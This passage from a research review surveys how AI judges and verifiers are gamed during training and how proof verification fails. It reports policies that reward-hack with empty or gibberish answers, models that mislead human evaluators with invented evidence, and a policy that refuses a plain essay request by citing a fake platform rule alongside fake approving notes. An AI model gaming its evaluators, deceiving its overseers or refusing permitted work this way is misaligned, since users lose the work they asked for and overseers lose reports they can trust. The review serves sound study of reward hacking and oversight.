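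When an off-the-shelf reasoning model gave the second opinion, the policy's best average over six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned that model for verification. On answers the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's true positive rate from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. The fine-tuned model was a better verifier on the static test, but the best policy trained with it averaged only 55.6%.

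To find out why, they gave GPT-4o the reference answers and had it mark 1,000 of the policy's responses at each checkpoint. The reward and GPT-4o's marks stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the reward rose sharply, GPT-4o's marks fell steeply, and accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish.

The off-the-shelf version accepted about 24% of answers that consisted of a meaningless symbol, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version. But the policy trained with the off-the-shelf version never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to do so.

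Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, have a more precise explanation. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy happens to produce it and the judge accepts it. The expected number of rewards that a trick earns per training step, which they call its exposure, is

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the trick, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and passes half the time has an exposure of about 2.6.

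To test this, the researchers planted 14 tricks, each a kind of empty or misleading answer, in a small policy's fine-tuning data at different rates, and trained the policy against seven judges. A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs, and doubling a trick's exposure roughly halved the time it needed to take hold. No trick took hold on easy questions, where an accepted trick earns a much smaller advantage.

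The comparison also included Huang and colleagues' two verifiers, one fine-tuned and one off-the-shelf. On hard questions, the policy learned a trick that fooled the verifier in all three runs with the fine-tuned version and in one of three with the off-the-shelf version. Both sets of runs started from the same policies, so the policy's strength can't explain the difference.

Exposure predicts only which trick the model learns first. Once most answers in a group use that trick, it no longer earns an above-average reward, and a trick that the judge accepts more often can replace it.

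Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses were such answers, and the control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A policy has to find an empty answer that works by chance, which may take a long run or never happen. But it writes fluent wrong solutions whenever it fails at a problem, so the verifier sees many of them from the first step.

### Fluent errors and judges without a reference

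In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school maths problems, using judges that had no reference answer. The judges gave a quick yes or no, and the reward came from the probabilities of yes and no. The table shows four of the twelve combinations. The first two columns of figures cover the policy's answers to 200 held-out problems. The last column covers the policy's answers during training, with the pass mark set so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

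| Judge | Policy | Correct, start → step 150 | Accepted, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

None of the twelve combinations gained more than 4 points of held-out accuracy. Training the larger policy on the answer key raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so it could improve more than it did with the judges' rewards. The smaller policy had no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge may be weak evidence about that judge.

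In one accepted answer, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and its only error was adding these to get 31 instead of 41. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less often, but even the 7B judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

Policies can also learn to address the judge. In the baseline runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to correctness. The policy began to write in an authoritative tone, rely on mathematical shortcuts, claim that problems were flawed and insert comments that appeared to come from the judge itself. Appeals to the judge had only small effects in Hwang and colleagues' fixed tests, but the researchers chose that wording in advance, whereas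 a policy in training can try thousands of variations, and the ones that work are reinforced.

A verifier that writes out a check of each step gives a policy other openings. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found three:

- The policy added an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer, and the verifier marked that one instead.
- When the reward included the share of steps marked correct, the policy split simple operations into many trivial steps.
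- Under a formula that divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step.

They stopped the first by rejecting answers in the wrong format, and avoided the other two by rewarding only the final verdict. With those constraints, the policy averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, against 44.1% with a verifier that marked each step without explaining why and 43.9% with a reward for matching the answer key. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so the 3.5-point lead over the answer-key reward isn't decisive. Still, a generative verifier can supply a useful reward, because a policy that was mainly learning to fool its verifier wouldn't match one trained on the true answers.

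### Policies trained with reasoning judges

In maths, an answer key shows when a policy is cheating. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied general requests, such as writing an essay, which have no such key. They followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design, in which a stronger model's scores are treated as the ground truth. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9.

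The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a step called distillation. They then had a round of reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

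where $s$ is now the gold judge's score and $\hat{s}$ is the smaller judge's. This second round mostly taught them to produce output in the right format.

Finally, they used the small judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the results on 1,000 new requests.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually overoptimised. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then dropped. Larger judges generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the drop, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving far from the original model didn't prevent it either.

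When distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters supplied the reward, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, and ended very high. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that reasoning had solved the problem.

When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the Llama policy refused, claiming that the platform forbids writing essays. It then marked the end of its response and added what looked like someone else's notes. The notes praised the refusal as correct and quoted a made-up platform policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected over 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores even though they did nothing the user had asked for.

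The researchers had seen similar tricks in early experiments, so the gold judge's prompt already included rules and formatting meant to block them. They rewrote the prompt several more times, sometimes adding rules aimed at this exact pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, when it judged answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The benchmark's requests differ from the ones in training, and the judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's instead of scoring a single answer. In creative writing, the Llama policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to refuse requests, beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and o3 scored 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the Llama policy scored 39.1%, compared with 86.8% for o3. The policies built from the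 two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark.

A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored higher still, at 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its outputs included extra requirements, presented as part of the request, that its own answer met and the rival's might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real wishes, which biased it towards the policy's answer.

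### What distillation and longer reasoning change

How often a small judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set said little about the policies it would produce. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Drop during training |
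| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Drop during training |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Drop during training |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Drop during training |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled first | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled first | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The two 4B reasoning judges differ by less than one point of agreement, but they led to opposite results. So reasoning alone wasn't enough, and the judge also had to learn its reasoning from the gold judge.

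Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that supervising a judge's reasoning can be more useful than supervising only its verdicts. A less encouraging explanation is that a small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably also picks up the gold judge's blind spots, so a policy trained to fool the small judge will fool the gold judge too. The outputs fit this explanation well, but it can't be complete, because they also fooled GPT-4.1, which the small judges never learned from. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

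The same doubt applies to the benefit of more reasoning. The researchers trained 8B judges on the gold judge's reasoning at three levels of effort. The judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict on average, and their agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. The gold judge's scores dropped most for policies trained with the low-effort judge and were better with the medium-effort judge. They were highest with the high-effort judge, but those policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. More reasoning clearly made the training judge harder to fool with tricks that the gold judge would reject, though it may have done little against tricks that the gold judge accepts.

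### The same effect on human evaluators

Human evaluators are similarly vulnerable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The rewards imitated human approval. For the reading questions, a reward model trained either on Chatbot Arena votes or on people's assessments of similar arguments supplied the reward. The programming model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

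The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training. Participants had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
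| Reading, assessments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, the models' errors misled people far less often.

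Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. The original sometimes defended one option and then chose the other, while the trained version invented plausible statistics and kept its argument consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

These evaluators took no part in the training. The models learned to satisfy a stand-in for human judgment, and what they learned also fooled people, much as the Llama policy's refusals fooled GPT-4.1. The Llama policy's failure is easier for a person to spot. Anyone who reads its output can see that it contains no essay, whereas Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage in front of them and still accepted most of the wrong answers.

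### Reduced, relocated or both

The evidence suggests that having judges write out their reasoning reduces exploitation but also changes the form it takes. Rahman and colleagues' policies improved on benchmarks with known answers, so that gain is real. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, distilled reasoning judges prevented policies from scoring well only with the judge that trained them, and some of the early, slow rise in the gold judge's scores may also be real improvement. But the policies later found a strategy that also fooled stronger judges. This is worse for developers in one respect, because a second judge can catch a policy that exploits a non-reasoning judge but may miss one that exploits a distilled reasoning judge. A policy of the latter kind may also climb a public leaderboard.

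Huang and colleagues argue for using non-reasoning verifiers in maths training, because a verifier that writes before it decides gives an answer more chances to influence it. They ran the training again with xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier that returns only a verdict. Its rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's marks, with no collapse. But the absence of reasoning may not explain this result, since xVerify only has to compare a maths answer with a reference, and it was trained differently from the verifiers that failed. On Liu and colleagues' open-ended requests, every non-reasoning judge failed.

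Researchers often measure reward hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a requirement as met only if all three agree that it is. Both papers caution that these judges are not ground truth. A low score from an independent judge is good evidence of a problem, as when the scores from GPT-4o fell in Huang and colleagues' run, but a high score is much weaker evidence of quality because the two judges may share a weakness. A unanimous panel is harder to fool than one judge, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies make many of the same errors.

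Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted from the record of a training run alone, which contains the questions, the answers, the verdicts and the model's parameters. They point out that this record would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or half of them were wrong, since correctness plays no part in the training. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other knowledge of what is correct. A developer who sees responses shrink to a few words does have such knowledge and will notice at once, but fluent errors are much harder to notice. Wen and colleagues tried a classifier on the model's internal activations. This method had almost perfectly detected the flawed programs of a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on their own trained model.

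Checking some of the accepted answers supplies information that the verifier's reward lacks. In the digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues corrected the training using the true labels of a quarter of the accepted answers, and the model ended up correct 95.2% of the time instead of 2.2%. Those labels were exact, but an auditor that is another model, or a person with three minutes per answer, will also miss some persuasive errors.

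## Judging written mathematical proofs

If a maths problem has a numerical answer, even a weak judge can compare final answers. A proof question usually states the conclusion, so right and wrong proofs end in the same place and the judge has to decide whether the steps hold. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim can invalidate a proof even if every later step follows correctly, and that there may be no surface sign of the error.

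Models rarely report their own failures either. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 people with olympiad experience grade more than 5,000 proofs by six models. Only 114 of the over 1,700 incorrect proofs included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. Some proofs reached the right answer through an unsound argument. When the graders also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

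The flaw can be very small. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, print a wrong proof of a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It asks for which positive integers $k$ the sum

$$\binom{n}{0}^k + \binom{n}{1}^k + \dots + \binom{n}{n}^k$$

is divisible by $n+1$, whatever positive whole number $n$ is. The answer is all even $k$, and gpt-oss-120b correctly ruled out the odd ones. For even $k$, it considered tables of zeros and ones with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, where every column has the same sum. The number of such tables is exactly the sum in question. It then placed the rows around a polygon with $n+1$ corners, with a marker at the remaining corner. Rotation sorts these polygons into groups of $n+1$, so their number is divisible by $n+1$.

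All of that is right, but the proof then claims that polygons and tables match one to one. In fact, the marker can sit at any of the $n+1$ corners, so each table gives $n+1$ polygons. The number of polygons is therefore divisible by $n+1$ whether or not the number of tables is. The proof also never uses the fact that $k$ is even, so the same argument with $k=1$ and $n=2$ would show that 4 is divisible by 3.

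GPT-5 accepted this proof at its high reasoning setting, writing that "the bijection and counting are clear" and that the conclusion matched the known answer.

### Grades, tournaments and marking schemes

The simplest way to judge a proof is to grade it alone, either by marking it correct or incorrect, or by scoring it on the olympiad scale from 0 to 7. Developers often average several grades of the same proof. In a tournament, the judge instead compares proofs of the same problem in pairs. A knockout among $n$ proofs takes $n-1$ comparisons, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ and usually picks better proofs. For both grading and comparing, the judge can receive a reference solution or a rubric that lists what earns and loses marks.

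When there are many proofs, some ways of choosing one need far more calls to the judge than others. Mahdavi and colleagues used a knockout tournament to cut 256 proofs to 16, then graded each survivor 32 times, which takes about 750 calls. Grading every proof 32 times would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640. On an olympiad problem at the limit of gpt-oss-120b's ability, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while the simpler selection method they used as a baseline never did. On smaller pools, neither averaged grades nor full tournaments were consistently better.

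Grading each step separately to catch single flaws worked poorly because it rejected too many correct proofs. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole proofs, 74% of those it accepted were correct, and it accepted 79% of the correct ones. When it judged each step and accepted a proof only if every step passed, 89% of the proofs it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 36% of the correct ones. Under this rule, a judge that wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps will pass a correct 20-step proof only 36% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

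### Seven acceptances among 48 wrong proofs

GPT-5 is a good judge of proofs by the usual measures. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, it agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when the majority of five verdicts was used. Two human graders agreed with each other 90.4% of the time.

Mahdavi and colleagues therefore tried to automate their grading with GPT-5. They gave it 48 proofs by gpt-oss-120b, 24 for each of Problems 5 and 6, two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted seven. It judged 85% of the proofs correctly, but its precision was zero because there were no correct proofs to accept. This is the extreme case of precision falling as correct answers become rarer. If each wrong proof had an independent 15% chance of passing, a batch of 24 would contain at least one accepted proof 98% of the time.

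Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five verdicts solved the problem. The failure of voting suggests that GPT-5 consistently missed at least some of the errors. The generator, gpt-oss-120b, is considerably weaker than GPT-5, so an unusually strong generator doesn't explain the failure.

Reference solutions may help weaker judges more than stronger ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that cheap judges match frontier models at pass-or-fail grading when they have a reference, and cites earlier work in which cheap judges trailed by about 10% without one. Dekoninck and colleagues found only small changes in accuracy from adding a reference, ranging from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7, and none were statistically significant. A reference can supply knowledge that a judge lacks, but a valid proof may differ from the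 reference, so the judge still has to check the candidate's steps.

### The word "triangle" and a row of dashes

High accuracy on a set of graded proofs doesn't show that a judge understands them. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that ignores the mathematics. It marks a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it marks the proof correct only if there is a row of three dashes. On the Open Proof Corpus test set, the rule was right 65.1% of the time, against 64.4% for Qwen3-8B and 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use dashes to separate sections.

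The 65% may be barely better than rejecting every proof, which would score 64% if, as Dekoninck and colleagues report, 36% of the test proofs are correct. But Mahdavi and colleagues list a baseline of 53%, so the two papers may describe different versions of the test set. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text provides stronger evidence, because it scored 75.3%, above Claude Sonnet 4's 70.6%.

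To test judges without these shortcuts, the researchers built a set of solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. For every problem, each generator contributed equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so knowing the problem or the generator doesn't help a judge predict whether the answer is right. A judge that accepts solutions at random has a precision of 50%.

They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B as a judge, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human label. The table compares its majority verdicts on 204 competition proofs and on the balanced set:

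| Judge | Proofs: precision | Proofs: correct ones accepted | Final answers: precision | Final answers: correct ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Standard prompt, after training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict prompt, no training | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Training more than doubled the judge's precision on proofs, but the 2-point gain on final answers is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the judge learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated without reasoning better about the mathematics.

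The other figures support this reading. On the balanced set, the judge accepted 44% of solutions with wrong answers before training and 10% afterwards, but its acceptance of solutions with right answers fell just as sharply. Its discriminability $d'$ fell from about 0.6 to 0.3. A strict prompt had nearly the same effect as training. Some of the new rejections may be correct, though, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

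### University proofs and expert graders

The largest comparison of model judges with human experts on university-level proofs is *QEDBENCH*, by Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026). Five models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, attempted 272 problems from ten fields. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven model judges graded them too. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass.

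The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three judges with them. The rates at which GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama failed correct proofs follow from the other figures, as do $d'$ and the criterion $c$:

| Judge | All proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Correct proofs failed | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
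| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 1.3 | −1.3 |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', partly because the wrong proofs it passed offset the correct ones it failed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts best across the range of fields, passed more than a third of the wrong proofs. Llama distinguished correct proofs from wrong ones nearly as well as DeepSeek-V3, but it passed proofs far more readily.

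Judges inflated average scores more in some fields than in others. The largest inflation in any field was 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max, both in combinatorics, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous. But the solvers also did badly in combinatorics (Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 27% of those problems and every one on differential equations), so there were more wrong proofs to overrate. An equally lenient judge would show less inflation in a field where most proofs are correct. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, probably because they penalised missing steps that specialists consider routine.

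The judges tended to excuse gaps that the experts noted in their comments. One solver assumed that a graph was finite so that its induction would end, although this wasn't given in the problem. In another problem, solvers took for granted the correspondence they were supposed to construct and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. Experts often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 for gaps like these, while judges tended to give credit for a persuasive structure.

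Formatting explains only a little of this. Llama's and Qwen's scores rose with the density of mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were about 0.16, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such effect. More detailed instructions didn't help either. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under one that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. (The researchers asked every judge for a score before any justification, so judges without a reasoning mode had no chance to write out a check.)

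### What selection still gains

A judge that makes many mistakes can still help find correct proofs by choosing among several attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each hard problem and judge them itself. People then graded the proofs it selected. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. Picking one that o4-mini had marked correct, or the one it had graded highest, raised this to 36%, and having it rank the proofs in a tournament raised it to 47%.

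The gain from grading proofs separately levelled off after about five proofs, but the gain from tournaments was still growing at eight. Side-by-side comparison may help for the reason Zhao and colleagues gave, which is that the points where two solutions diverge show a judge where to look. But eight proofs is a small pool, so we can infer little from it about pools of hundreds.

Selection helps less when the question misleads the judge. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) altered 501 competition problems from 2025 so that each asked for a proof of a false statement. GPT-5 tried to prove the false statement in 28.5% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%. In a separate test, two Qwen3 models each wrote four responses to each problem and chose one by tournament. The share of false proofs fell from 55.5% to about 50% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 64.9% to about 57% for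 the 235-billion-parameter model.

Both could have done much better by picking an honest response whenever the four included one. Instead, the judge often preferred a proof of the false statement to a response that pointed out the error, possibly because refusing to prove the statement looks like failing to do the task. Repeated self-checking worked better for the smaller model, reducing its rate to 43.1%, and to 32.1% when the instructions also warned that the statement might be false.

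### Separating the search for errors from the check

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system with separate components for finding possible errors in a proof and checking them. The tasks differ because finding an error in a long proof means searching all of it, while a suspected error can be checked by examining one claim. A proposer reads the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and lists possible errors in each part. A validator then examines each proposed error with the full proof in view and labels it unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times per error, and the error's score is the share of "substantial" labels. OSVerify rejects the proof if the highest score passes a threshold.

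On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b was better at checking specific errors than at judging whole proofs. The area under the curve, which measures how well scores separate two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.90 for specific errors and 0.68 for whole proofs.

The aim is to spare experts from reading wrong proofs without discarding many correct ones. An expert reads 1/precision proofs for each correct one, and precision rises as the judge rejects more wrong proofs. Nie and colleagues therefore compare methods by the share of wrong proofs they reject while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. These are the results with gpt-oss-120b:

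| Method | Putnam competition | Pandit and colleagues' olympiad set | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the judge rejected too many correct proofs to meet the limit. If 1% of research proofs were correct, an expert would read about 68 proofs to find each correct one after voting, 45 after OSVerify and 40 with the trained validator. On the research problems, OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens.

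The Putnam result deserves some suspicion. Its correct proofs are official solutions and its wrong ones come from language models, so a validator could score higher by telling the two styles apart, much as the dashes identified correct proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. Training on similar Putnam data also improved results far more on this set than on the others. The research set has expert labels for both kinds of proof, and training added only 4 points there. All three sets are small, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they tested. A 5% limit on wrongful rejections allows only one among the 35 correct research proofs.

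Looking harder for errors also creates false alarms. Because OSVerify uses the highest score, every additional proposed error is another chance to reject a correct proof. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, found a related problem in a test on 21 research proofs. A judge that read whole proofs caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed used a rigorous format to present false mathematics that was unfamiliar to the model. Sun's method, which makes the judge expand each step and state the source of every fact, rejected all 10 invalid proofs but also 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one of those 3, the judge refused to assume a property that specialists in the field take for granted.

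### How the newest models do

Few controlled studies have yet measured how well late-2026 models judge proofs. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that a structured grading procedure cut false acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5 with Luna-6, a recent model. But across written proofs, the procedure also increased wrongful rejections and didn't improve overall agreement with human graders, as often happens when a judge becomes stricter.

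Individual cases show that the best models still miss errors. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in the draft, but OSVerify found one running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Running on GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues tested. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the preprints' main conclusions still held.

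These examples show that a frontier model can repeatedly accept a fluent but flawed research proof, and that how a developer organises the check can matter more than using the newest model. Liu helped build OSVerify and chose the examples, which don't show how often it raises false alarms or misses errors.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof avoids this failure. The author writes the statement and every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic, so a confident tone or elegant structure has no effect on the result. If the formal statement is right, a proof that passes is correct, however few people have read it. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it in Lean. According to Liu, the proof is reportedly about 17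 million lines long, which is too long for any human referee to read.

The developer has to make sure that the kernel actually checks the proof. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on conjectures about integer sequences. Its agents can run commands on the machine where they work, so they could in principle alter Lean itself, add a convenient axiom or change the theorem's statement. The researchers therefore take only the text of the proof, compile it with a clean copy of Lean, and compare the result with the theorem they specified. They also run every part through a fresh kernel, because some Lean code can add claims that the kernel never checked.

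Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so careless subtraction can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. In September 2026, OpenAI released its proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and critics disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so experts have much less text to check.

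Formal proofs used to be much harder for models to write than proofs in ordinary language. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 83% of a set of university competition problems in ordinary language, while the best formal model they compared solved less than 19% of the full benchmark. The gap has since narrowed a lot. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs.

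Formalising a research argument in Lean still depends on its library having the relevant definitions and theorems, and many new proofs are written only in ordinary language. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days, three were withdrawn because of a sign error, and fourteen more needed revision.

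## Ways to make a verifier harder to fool

Formal checking works only for claims that can be stated in a language like Lean. Adding warnings or rubrics to a judge's prompt mostly makes the judge stricter. Developers can also train a verifier on convincing errors, combine many judgments, or show the judge an argument against the answer. Many of these remedies help against a fixed generator, but fewer researchers have tested them against a generator that adapts in response.

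### A game between a prover and a verifier

Retraining a judge on near-empty answers fixes a weakness that researchers already know about. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to search for new ones. This generator, called the prover, solves grade-school maths problems under either a "helpful" prompt, which asks for a correct solution, or a "sneaky" prompt, which asks for one with a subtle flaw. The verifier is a much smaller scalar reward model.

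Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier trains on correct and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to score the correct ones higher. In the first round, all of these come from the untrained prover. Later rounds add solutions that the prover wrote in both roles in earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier. Let $v$ be how far a solution's score lies above the average for that problem. If $v$ is positive, the solution earns $v$ when it suits the role (correct if helpful, wrong if sneaky) and $-v$ when it doesn't. Any other solution earns $-1$.

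Both models restart from their original state each round, so only the verifier's training data changes.

In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds it needed more training to do this, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution's only mistake is calculating 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each person $100 instead of $75.

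Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifiers against generators that adapted to them. They trained new sneaky provers from scratch with three different rewards and counted the steps each needed to find an exploit. From the second round onwards, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute resisted all three attacks for 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable for several more rounds. This is good evidence of greater robustness, but it covers only three kinds of attack and limited training.

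If the game's two roles write in different styles, the verifier can learn to recognise the style instead of the error. At the end of the first round, a small classifier could tell the two roles' solutions apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it hardly could, so the verifier had to rely on something other than style. With a different reward that put more weight on being right or wrong than on being convincing, the styles stayed distinct and the verifier didn't improve steadily.

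### What the game does for people, and what it costs

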